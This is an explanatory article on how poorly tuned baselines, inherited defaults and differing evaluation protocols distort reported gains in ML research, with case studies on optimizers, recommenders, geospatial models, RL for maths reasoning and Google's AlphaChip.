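Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model about twice as fast by tuning only the learning rate in that recipe. A new optimizer compared with AdamW at the original settings could therefore appear twice as fast even if it were no faster than a tuned AdamW.

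Using the same settings for every optimizer can still make a comparison unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer, so using either value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

Against the tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast. The best ones were Muon, SOAP and Kron, which treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of rescaling every weight separately. Their advantage shrank as models grew:

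| Model size | Speedup of the best alternatives |
|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | up to 1.4 |
| 300 to 520 million | about 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |

Even the remaining 1.1-fold speedup may have little practical value, because it is measured in tokens rather than time and matrix-based optimizers take longer per step. Good implementations keep the extra time below 10%, but that could still use up much of a 10% saving in data. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, the model trained with Muon averaged 67.0% on ten language tasks, compared with 67.2% for the model trained with AdamW.

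Some optimizer papers had tuned their baseline, with mixed results. The SOAP paper searched separately for good AdamW settings, and its claimed 1.4× speedup was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, and AdamW worked best there with a much lower learning rate than it does on shuffled data. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters. A tuned baseline can therefore still be weak because of a flaw elsewhere in the code.

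The point in training at which researchers compare optimizers also matters. Wen and colleagues found that loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so an optimizer that leads halfway through may lose by the end. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) trained a text model with seven optimizers, one of which, Schedule-Free AdamW, keeps its learning rate constant after a short warm-up. It had the lowest error at every check from step 7,500 to step 25,500, but finished last after the other six overtook it as their learning rates fell.

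### Why optimizer studies still disagree

Small tuning errors can look like large speedups because a language model's loss falls very slowly as computing power increases. If the loss *L* is proportional to *C⁻ᵅ*, where *C* is the amount of compute, then for small changes

**change in C (%) ≈ −(1/α) × change in L (%)**

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of α as low as 0.05. The multiplier is then 20, so if poor settings make the loss 2% worse, offsetting them takes roughly 40% more compute. A baseline with such settings would make an equally good optimizer look about 1.4 times as fast.

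This sensitivity helps explain why even careful studies disagree. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. On their largest models, with 720 million parameters, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS. Both change how AdamW uses past gradients, the signals that show which way to adjust each weight. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that Muon and other matrix-based optimizers beat MARS, though they did not test AdEMAMix.

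Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with small batches, where gradients are noisy and methods that average out the noise do well. Small batches can't explain why AdEMAMix and MARS also led in the 720-million-parameter test, which used batches of a million tokens. For that test, Wen and colleagues point to learning rates. Semenov and colleagues used values of 0.001 to 0.002, some carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at a similar size.

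One of Semenov and colleagues' own experiments gives this explanation some support. When they tried five learning rates on a small model, SOAP and an improved version of Muon both did best at 0.002, the highest of the five, so an even higher rate might have worked better.

Semenov and colleagues also showed that inherited defaults can determine the result of a comparison. The paper that introduced SOAP had used a popular codebase with very low weight decay, a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak, and an extra term in the loss. On a model of 583 million parameters, SOAP outperformed AdamW with these settings, but AdamW did better with higher weight decay, a lower final learning rate and no extra term. The SOAP researchers had tuned their baseline, but some of the settings they inherited still seem to have hurt its performance.

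Poor tuning can also hide a real improvement. Qiu and colleagues tuned four optimizers thoroughly on a 190-million-parameter model and used mathematical scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo (an older matrix-based optimizer) then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team kept both settings constant instead, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even a scaling rule that works well for AdamW reduced Muon's speedup to below 1.1 times on the largest model.

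This finding challenges the conclusion that speedups shrink with model size. Wen and colleagues did not retune Muon's weight decay for larger models, because their search on small ones suggested that only its learning rate needed adjusting. Qiu and colleagues found that both mattered, which may explain part of the difference. To check their rules, they doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay on the larger models and found no improvement for any of the four optimizers. But they trained with only about 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues used up to eight times as many. The two studies also used different training data and batch sizes, so it is still unclear whether speedups shrink with model size.

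*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original study, reports larger gains from changing the optimizers themselves. It replaces weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. Hyperball also makes tuning easier. As models became wider or deeper, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with two to four without it.

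The same researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with Muon and Hyperball and reached a loss 0.04 lower than with AdamW. They chose the settings for both runs by hand, so this result is weaker evidence than the tests with systematic tuning.

Bolatov and colleagues came closer to tuning optimizers equally. They tested seven optimizers on four tasks with diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text, molecules or images. Each optimizer got the same number of trials on a given task, either 50 or 100, and the researchers retrained its best version three times with different random seeds. AdamW lost by a statistically clear margin on two tasks. On one, a dataset of molecules, the differences were only 0.1–0.3%. On the other, a set of news sentences, Muon's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was about 10% lower than AdamW's. No optimizer won on all four tasks.

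Even in the study by Bolatov and colleagues, equal trial counts did not guarantee equally good tuning. Ten of the chosen values lay at the edge of the range they searched, so a better value may lie outside it. They also used the same untuned warm-up length throughout, which they acknowledge was not the best for any optimizer.

The studies agree more about the original speedup claims than about how the optimizers rank. In systematic comparisons at around a billion parameters, Wen, Qiu and their colleagues found that better optimizers gave speedups of 1.1 to 1.4 times, well short of twofold. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, also found no optimizer that is generally twice as fast as AdamW.

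### Tuned simple recommenders against newer models

Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tested whether new neural recommender models still outperform older, simpler methods when those methods are properly tuned. They reported the results in a 2019 conference paper and a larger journal study, *A Troubling Analysis*. In almost every case they examined, at least one traditional method beat the neural model.

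Their two papers cover different samples, so their counts should not be mixed. The researchers could reproduce 12 of 26 papers (46%) in the journal study and just under 40% in the conference paper.

Ferrari Dacrema and two colleagues later repeated the exercise in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, which covers recommenders that try to infer a person's intent. They found 88 articles and narrowed them to 13 recent ones from leading conferences and journals. They could run the code of five (38%), so by this measure little had changed since the conference paper.

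The researchers tested each of the five models with its original code, data and evaluation method. They then ran up to six simple methods on the same data. One recommends the most popular items to everyone. ItemKNN and UserKNN look for similar items or similar users. P³α and RP³β follow links from a user to items, then to other users of those items, then to new items. The last, EASE, is the linear model that also did well in the BPR study. The researchers tuned these methods with an automated search of 35 to 50 trials.

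Each of the five new models was less accurate than at least one simple method. The table shows results on one dataset for each model. The scores are recall@20, except for IDS4NR, which is scored by recall@10.

| New model | Dataset | Published score | Score when rerun | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCF (2020) | Gowalla | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.183 (RP³β) |
| KGIN (2021) | Alibaba-iFashion | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0.122 (ItemKNN) |
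| IDS4NR (2022) | MovieLens | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.185 (EASE) |
| DCCF (2023) | Gowalla | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.245 (RP³β) |
| BIGCF (2024) | Gowalla | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.245 (RP³β) |

The results for DCCF and BIGCF are the most convincing. The researchers reproduced the published scores closely, and every simple method they could run, apart from the list of popular items, beat both models on all three datasets. The case against KGIN is less clear. Its published recall on another dataset, Amazon Book, is 0.168, slightly higher than the best simple method's 0.166, although the KGIN authors' code reached only 0.143.

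IDS4NR is a special case because its creators designed it to recommend unfamiliar items as well as accurate ones. On MovieLens, it recommended a much wider range of films than the simple methods did. According to the study's text, simple methods also win on a score combining accuracy, range and novelty, but the study's table shows IDS4NR ahead on MovieLens. The study therefore shows that IDS4NR is less accurate than the simple methods, but not that it is worse at everything it was built to do.

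All five original papers used a fixed embedding size, or a narrow range of sizes, for some or all of their baselines. The size was 64 for most of DGCF's baselines and all of KGIN's, 50 for IDS4NR's and 32 for DCCF's. The KGIN paper says this was done "for a fair comparison". But a shared size can lower a baseline's score, especially if it is too small to store enough information about each user and item. For one baseline, the DGCF paper searched only sizes between 55 and 75, though the baseline's original paper had used 100 on a different dataset.

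BIGCF follows DCCF's evaluation closely, including the small fixed embedding size, and most of the scores for the baselines the two papers share are identical. Both papers therefore claimed progress over the same poorly tuned baselines.

None of the five papers came with code for tuning the baselines, so nobody can tell how much of each paper's reported improvement over them came from the fixed embedding size. The re-test doesn't measure this either, because it added simple methods instead of retuning the original baselines.

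### Whether re-testers favour the old methods

Researchers who re-test published models can also introduce bias, since a finding of no progress attracts attention just as a new record does. In the intent-aware study, the researchers tuned the simple methods with 35 to 50 trials on each dataset but ran the new models with settings from the models' authors or, for DGCF, from other researchers. The study that found a tuned BPR ahead of the neural model Mult-VAE had a similar imbalance.

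The main defence of this unequal tuning is that the new models' creators had already searched for good settings, because they wanted their models to win on these same datasets. The re-testers also compared the simple methods with the published scores, which reflect whatever tuning the creators had done, and in most cases the simple methods beat those too.

Published hyperparameters aren't always good ones. With the one set its authors supplied, DGCF had a recall of 0.133 on Gowalla, well below the published 0.179. Settings from other researchers, who had tuned DGCF systematically, raised its recall to 0.173. A re-test that used only the authors' settings would have made DGCF look much weaker than it is. Even after tuning, it remained behind RP³β on all three datasets.

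Training time is one reason re-testers don't tune every model equally. In the intent-aware study, training KGIN once on its largest dataset took about 33 hours, while ItemKNN took less than three minutes. On the same hardware, fifty trials would take about two hours of training for ItemKNN and 68 days for KGIN. Giving both methods equal time would favour ItemKNN even more. A company choosing a recommender might consider that fair, because it would have to pay for the tuning, but it is a poor test of which model performs better when fully tuned.

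Comparing a new model with the best of six simple methods also favours the simple methods, because the highest of six scores is likely to be inflated by chance. If all seven were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of one point, the best of the six would lead the new model by about 1.3 points on average. This might matter for DGCF, whose recall on Gowalla was within 6% of the best simple method's. It can't explain the results for DCCF and BIGCF, which also scored below the weakest of the personalised simple methods.

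Nobody knows how many trials the new models originally had, so a tuned simple method that beats one of them may owe its lead to a larger budget. Under the rule from Dodge and colleagues about unequal budgets, the re-tests therefore don't establish that the newer designs are worse. They do undermine the published claims, because a model reported as the best so far should beat well-known simple methods that take only hours to tune.

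Re-tests do not always favour the older method. The intent-aware study cites work by Anelli and colleagues on recommenders that learn from the network of links between users and items. In that work, some complex models still outperformed traditional baselines that had been extensively tuned.

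## Evaluation settings and numbers copied from earlier papers

A faithful, well-tuned baseline can still get a misleading score, because the score also depends on how researchers run the test. For instance, LeWorldModel's released weights reached 84% of goals under one published protocol and 14% under another.

Two groups' evaluations can differ at every step. They may split the data differently, crop the images differently, give a language model different prompts, or compute a metric differently under the same name. Suppose a model draws land-use maps from satellite images, and the metric is intersection over union (IoU). For each land type, this is the area that both the predicted and the true map assign to that type, divided by the area that at least one of them assigns to it. The model scores 90% on forest, which covers nine tenths of the land, and 30% on cashew plantations, which cover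 the rest. The plain average is 60%, while the average weighted by area is 84%, and either could appear in a results table as "mean IoU".

Differences in evaluation settings distort comparisons most when a paper compares a number copied from earlier work with a new measurement. Suppose a baseline's paper reports 31%, and a new model scores 34% under an easier protocol that would have given the baseline 35%. The new paper then shows its model three points ahead, although it would be one point behind if both were tested under the easier protocol.

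### An audit of geospatial foundation models

A geospatial foundation model learns from large collections of satellite images, and other people then adapt it to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (May 2026), Corley, Lehmann and colleagues examined how well reported scores agree across 152 papers from 2019 to 2025.

The researchers collected 11,488 results and treated two as the same experiment if both used the same model, benchmark, metric, type of evaluation and share of the training data. The type of evaluation could be fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, or a linear probe, which freezes the model and trains only a small layer on top. They left out generic baselines, such as untrained networks, and object-detection benchmarks, where papers use "mAP" for several different metrics.

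Of these combinations, 252 had scores from at least two papers. For half of the 252, the highest and lowest scores were within about 0.1 points of each other. But for 47 (19%), they differed by at least 5 points, for 18 by at least 10, and for six by more than 20. Repeated runs under a fixed protocol typically differ by about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps.

The small median difference probably overstates how well independent tests agree, because a copied score matches its source exactly. Seven papers report a score for the Scale-MAE model on the same benchmark, but Corley and colleagues warn that a repeated score doesn't show that each group ran the test.

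The table shows six of the ten largest gaps.

| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | What the papers leave unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | UCMerced | 43.5 | 88.8 | Prompts, model version, scoring and choice of images |
| CROMA | m-Cashew-Plantation | 30.1 | 62.2 | The decoder |
| DOFA | m-Cashew-Plantation | 27.7 | 53.9 | The decoder |
| Satlas | m-Cashew-Plantation | 25.1 | 49.1 | The decoder |
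| Scale-MAE | NWPU-RESISC45 | 78.0 | 95.7 | Whether one group froze the model |
| ResNet-50 | OSCD | 25.1 | 38.9 | Whether one group really used the smaller ResNet-18 |

The three highest scores on m-Cashew-Plantation all come from one paper, SatDiFuser, which used a multi-layer decoder called UPerNet to turn each model's internal numbers into a map. The lowest scores come from two other papers that give few details about their decoders. A stronger decoder would explain why all three models scored 24 to 32 points higher in SatDiFuser, though Corley and colleagues could not confirm this. CROMA comes first and Satlas last in both columns, so the protocol seems to have changed the scores far more than the ranking. But a group that tested a new model with UPerNet and copied its baselines from the low column could report a lead of over 20 points for a model no better than CROMA.

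The ten largest gaps are not fully independent, because several involve the same papers. SatDiFuser reports the high score in three of them, one pair of papers accounts for three more, another pair accounts for two, and a single paper reports the low score in the last two. A few unusual protocols could therefore cause much of the disagreement.

Some pairs may also compare different experiments. Language models extracted the results, and five people checked a sample from 37 papers. They usually agreed with the extracted scores but often disagreed about the protocol or the share of training data, two of the labels Corley and colleagues used for matching. The audit therefore shows that people who read the papers closely often can't tell whether two scores are comparable, but it doesn't show that 47 results failed to replicate.

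Anyone with a model's weights can settle the question by testing it again, but 59 of the 152 papers (39%) release none. The researchers explicitly withhold the weights for 26 of these, and the auditors couldn't find any for the other 33. Twenty-nine of the 59 have public code, so a new group could retrain the model, but this would cost much more than testing it and might not produce the same model. The share without weights falls to 30% among papers from major conferences and journals.

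Results can't always be copied from earlier papers, because those papers may not have used the same benchmarks. The 143 papers used 401 benchmarks between them, and 50 of the papers used none of the ten most common ones.

### The starting score in reinforcement learning for reasoning

Research on language-model reasoning shows the effect of evaluation settings with almost no error from rebuilding models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts maths problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The claimed improvement is the trained model's score minus the starting model's. Nobody has to rebuild the starting model, which serves as the baseline, because its weights are usually public. If its score is too low, the error comes from how it was tested.

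*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much test settings affect results by running nine models on three sets of maths problems and changing one setting at a time. One setting, temperature, controls how randomly a model picks each word, and another, top-p, limits the choice to the most likely words.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
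|---|---|
| Random seed | Up to 15 points |
| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points |
| Evaluation software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another |

The effects are large partly because the tests have few problems. AIME'24, a popular competition set, has 30, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such tests.

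Two other settings, the output length limit and the prompt, can lower a score without any warning. A tight length limit can cut a model off before it reaches an answer. Instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template, the markup that presents a question as part of a conversation, while some base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, do better without it. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore be unfair, just as using the same embedding size can.

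Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under one protocol, with settings chosen for each model. The table shows some of the results, in percent. DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill model on solutions generated by its larger R1 model.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
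| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

For models that started from R1-Distill, most of the claimed gains disappeared. The Open-RS paper had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the new runs showed no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues say DeepScaleR is the only model with robust gains. In their table, however, FastCuRL comes within 3.3 points of DeepScaleR on all six tests and beats it on three.

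Gains over the Qwen base model held up much better, at 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. They were mostly absent on the newer AIME'25 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the older tests. On MATH-500, all three models scored below the 82.9% achieved by Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

### A disputed baseline of 49%

In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developers or Hochlehnert and colleagues had. In several cases, that higher score also exceeded the trained model's. They suspected that the low scores came from unsuitable prompt formats, programs that failed to find the model's answer, poor temperature settings, short output limits and a lack of worked examples in the prompt. All of these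 can be fixed without training the model.

One of the seven papers had attracted particular attention. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers, and its MATH-500 score still rose by up to 25 points. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper and the dispute, gives its starting score as 49.4%, compared with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. Subtracting this difference of 14.9 points from each published gain gives a rough correction:

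| What training rewarded | Published gain | Gain over a starting score of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Random choice | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| The right format | 16.4 | 1.5 |

By this estimate, about half of the gain from correct answers and less than a third of the gain from random rewards remain. But the correction subtracts a score measured under one protocol from one measured under another, the same mistake that inflates leads elsewhere. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and ran no new tests. If the better protocol also raised the trained models' scores, more of each gain would remain.

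The figure for correct answers is at least plausible, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found gains of 12 to 15 points when they tested similar models and the starting model under the same protocol. The figure for random rewards has no such check.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that the team's results hold across several prompts. It also reports that putting meaningless filler text in the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. The filler text beat every established prompt the team tried. This supports the critics in one respect, because it shows that the model can gain about 20 points without being taught any mathematics. It also shows that no single number is the model's true starting score. A revised version of the paper from February 2026 keeps the 21.4-point gain and warns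 that such gains may not reflect real improvements in ability.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that one cause of low starting scores was Qwen's official chat template, which substantially lowered the base models' accuracy on MATH-500. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to the accuracy it already had without the template.

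The same study suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500 problems during training, which better evaluation settings can't fix. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of them word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither completed any from a newer set of problems. A higher score on MATH-500 could therefore mean that Qwen had become better at recalling the problems. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

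The cause of the gains from random rewards was still in dispute in October 2026. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training, lists three competing explanations: a quirk of the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing tendencies, memorised test problems, and the strength of the starting model. The studies behind these explanations used different prompts, models and training settings, so their results don't settle the dispute.

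The number of attempts can also differ between the two sides of a comparison. Some papers count a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, a metric called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of solving the problem is

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If one correct attempt is enough to count a problem as solved, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt scores 10% with one attempt and 81% with 16. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that some reported gains come from giving the trained model more attempts than the starting model. Several well-known gains shrank or disappeared when the paper compared models using the same number of attempts, prompts and dataset versions. The paper still considers the training method effective.

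### One set of answers, several gains

The program that reads the answers can change a result even when the model's output stays the same. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice science test. Before reinforcement learning, the model ended one response with a sentence naming option B. Afterward, it put the letter B in a box, using a LaTeX command common in mathematics. Both answers were right, but a program that accepts only boxed answers would mark the first one wrong.

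Lyu scored 500 pairs of answers from these two models with several programs, most of them copied from public code:

| Where the program looks for the answer | Apparent gain from training |
|---|---|
| Only in a box | 30.6 points |
| In a box or an explicit statement (Lyu's own program) | 9.8 points |
| In a box, then for letters in the text | 1.0 point |
| On a line starting with "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

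The "Answer:" program looks for a format that Lyu's prompts didn't specify, so its result is weak evidence about the models. The 9.8-point figure is probably also too high, because Lyu's program missed some of the starting model's answers that the program in the third row found.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the public programs reported an average gain of 22.5 points. Lyu's program measured a gain of 4.0 points on the same outputs, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format of the answers. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the share was 77%.

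This result doesn't apply to every model or test. In the one larger pair with gains to analyse, at 32 billion parameters, format explained only about 2% of the gain. Format explained almost none of the gain on MATH-500, where both the starting and trained models boxed nearly all their answers. Lyu chose the prompts and ran some of the programs on tests that the programs' developers had not used them for, so 82% is not an estimate of the error in any published paper. SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained the four models, used a script based on code that does read letters in the text.

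Training length may also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly taught a model to format its answers. After 2,000 more steps, its accuracy under lenient scoring, which ignores format, rose from 30% to 41%, so the longer training also improved the answers themselves.

### Copying a score or measuring it again

A copied score carries over any mistakes the original researchers made, along with their tuning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced one such mistake through several papers. Researchers usually train a reasoning model with supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Several newer methods mix the two, and their creators reported better results than the usual sequence.

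Limozin and colleagues found that two bugs in popular training software had weakened the fine-tuned baseline. To save memory, the software splits each batch of examples into smaller parts, and it should add up the corrections from all of them before updating the model. The first bug made it use only the corrections from the first part. The second made it give short and long parts equal weight. If one part has 900 words with an average loss of 1 and another has 100 words with an average loss of 3, the overall average should be 1.2, but the software calculated 2.

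Fixing both bugs raised the baseline's average score on six tests from 48.3 to 54.0. The newer methods ran on different software that didn't have the first, more serious bug, so that bug lowered only the baseline's scores. One of the papers, on a method called Prefix-RFT, took its baseline scores from an earlier paper on a method called LUFFY, so the error spread to a group that may never have run the faulty code.

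Measuring a baseline again would have given that group a chance to notice the problem, but new runs are uncertain too. When Limozin and colleagues reimplemented LUFFY, it averaged 46.3 on six maths tests, compared with 50.1 in its own paper. The difference could come from the evaluation, an error in the new version or chance, since they ran it only once. Having both scores shows that the corrected standard sequence, at 57.0, leads either way, by 6.9 points over the published score and 10.7 over the new one.

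Limozin and colleagues' headline result also depends on a copied score. Their 3.8-point lead over SRFT, the best of the newer methods, comes from comparing their own runs with SRFT's published score of 53.2. On tests outside mathematics, SRFT's published average of 62.5 is higher than their 59.9. They didn't run SRFT, so a difference in protocol could have affected either result.

The best choice depends mostly on what the original researchers released. If they released the weights, a new group can run the exact model on its own test, which removes the protocol difference without adding rebuild error. It still has to find a suitable prompt and settings, as the Qwen results show. If only code is available, the group has to retrain the model, and small differences in software or data can change the result. If there is only a paper, it has to rebuild the model and risks losses like those in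 the unofficial versions of GRU4Rec.

In that last case, copying may be more accurate, especially if the benchmark has a fixed split and shared scoring code. Half of the matched results in the geospatial audit agreed almost exactly, but one in five differed by at least 5 points, enough to reverse many published comparisons. A protocol difference can favour either method, while a careless rebuild usually weakens the baseline. But researchers are probably more likely to look for a protocol problem when it hurts their own model, so published protocol errors may also favour the new method.

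In a small study, *Reproducing FACTER*, Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt FACTER, a method that rewrites a language model's prompt to keep its recommendations from depending on a person's gender, age or occupation. The original paper had compared FACTER with a method called UP5, but the new group couldn't get UP5 to work because its public repository lacked the trained weights and had incompatible code. They therefore included the original paper's UP5 scores for reference only and based their conclusions on methods they had run themselves.

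This caution made sense, because the accuracy of their recommendations differed from the published figures. They traced the difference to the original paper, which did not clearly say which items count as correct recommendations. They had to guess, and counted the next ten items each person reviewed as correct. A copied UP5 score would have been based on a different set of correct answers from the scores beside it. The study therefore leaves open whether FACTER is better than UP5.

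## Two systems published without full code: Google's chip placement and AlphaFold 3

The official GRU4Rec code was public, so Hidasi and Czapp could measure how far the unofficial versions fell short of it. Researchers at Google published two prominent systems without full code. One arranges the parts of a computer chip, and the other, AlphaFold 3, predicts the shapes of biological molecules. Outsiders who tested the chip system got worse results than its creators had reported, and the two sides have argued since 2023 about why. The rebuilds of AlphaFold 3 have caused much less argument, and some of their successors now outperform the original.

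### How the chip-placement method works

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, each containing macros (large components such as memories) and many more standard cells (small logic gates). Engineers have to position both so that wires stay short, signals arrive on time and no area needs more wires than it can hold. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to place the macros, a job that can take human experts months. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

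AlphaChip divides the block into a grid and places one macro at a time on a grid cell. After the last macro, a separate program positions clusters of standard cells by pulling connected parts together and pushing overlapping parts apart. Commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a layout, far too long for a training step, so AlphaChip learns from a quick substitute called the proxy cost:

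**proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density**

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ are their weights. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm whose undocumented details caused trouble for people rebuilding models, adjusts the network so that layouts that score well become more likely. The network gets no feedback until it has placed every macro. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes the method as needing many attempts to learn.

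The network is also meant to improve with experience. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks, then fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each new block. They compared it with human engineers and RePlAce, an academic placement program, on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. AlphaChip had the smallest worst-case timing error on all five. Its layouts used less wire than the engineers' on three blocks and slightly more on two, which fits the paper's description of them as "superior or comparable" to human ones.

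### What Google released, and when

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | A preprint describing the method |
| June 2021 | The *Nature* paper, with code available "upon reasonable request" |
| January 2022 | Circuit Training, a code repository for the method |
| September 2024 | An addendum in *Nature* and a pre-trained network |

Circuit Training left out the TPU blocks, so nobody outside Google could repeat the pre-training or the main experiment. It also left out the pre-trained network. Two important functions, positioning the standard cells and calculating the proxy cost, came as compiled files that users could run but not read.

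Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found four significant contradictions between the code and the paper:

- The code expects a block whose parts already have rough positions, which it uses to group the standard cells. The paper doesn't mention this.
- The paper sets λ and γ to 0.01. The code sets λ to 0.5 and γ to 1, and a Google engineer recommended 0.5 for both.
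- The paper puts clusters of standard cells at the centres of grid cells, but the code doesn't require this.
- The paper describes the connections between parts using the distance between registers (small storage elements), while the code counts only direct connections.

The weights can change what the network is trained to optimize. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs on Ariane, a public processor design, the final layout had costs of 0.091 for wirelength, 0.529 for density and 0.902 for congestion. Wirelength makes up 11% of the total when the density and congestion weights are both 0.5, and 86% when they are both 0.01, assuming that the paper and the code scale the three terms in the same way. Under that assumption, a rebuilder who followed the paper would have trained the network mainly to shorten wires.

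### The 2023 comparison

Cheng and Kahng, of the University of California, San Diego, were not neutral outsiders, because they had helped develop RePlAce, one of the baselines that AlphaChip had beaten. However, Kahng had also written the commentary that *Nature* published with the AlphaChip paper.

Their team worked out what the two compiled functions do and published open versions. They also wrote a program for simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s that the *Nature* paper had used as a baseline. The program starts with a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout's score and sometimes accepts ones that worsen it, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a poor layout. Their version allowed more kinds of change than the one in the *Nature* paper, so it was probably a stronger baseline.

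The team ran Google's code for AlphaChip itself, so rebuild errors were less likely to affect the comparison than its phrase "massive reimplementation" suggests. The larger uncertainty was whether the released code, without pre-training, performed like the system in the paper.

The team tested three designs in two older manufacturing processes and completed each layout with commercial software. The table shows how total wire length differed from AlphaChip's, so negative numbers mean less wire.

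| Design and process | Simulated annealing | Commercial placer | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | −18% | −17% | −4% |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | −16% | −37% | −30% |
| MemPool, 45 nm | +2% | −17% | −13% |
| Ariane, 12 nm | −8% | −14% | +6% |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | −27% | −41% | −36% |
| MemPool, 12 nm | −1% | −18% | −11% |

Simulated annealing also reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of the six cases, although AlphaChip is trained specifically to lower that cost. AlphaChip did better on timing, with a smaller total timing error than simulated annealing in four cases and than the commercial placer in three.

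The difference in proxy cost is too large to be due to chance. Over 18 training runs on the 45 nm Ariane design, AlphaChip averaged 0.893 with a standard deviation of 0.046. Simulated annealing averaged 0.753 over six runs and hardly varied. It was also faster, taking 12.5 hours on 320 processor threads, while AlphaChip's training took 32 to 81 hours on eight GPUs and nearly 200 processors.

Simulated annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip on each of 17 older academic designs. *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished Google manuscript, had reported a similar result on these designs. But on 15 of the 17, AlphaChip's wires were longer in the San Diego runs than in the manuscript. The manuscript apparently used an internal Google version of AlphaChip, so the public code, as the San Diego team ran it, may have been somewhat weaker.

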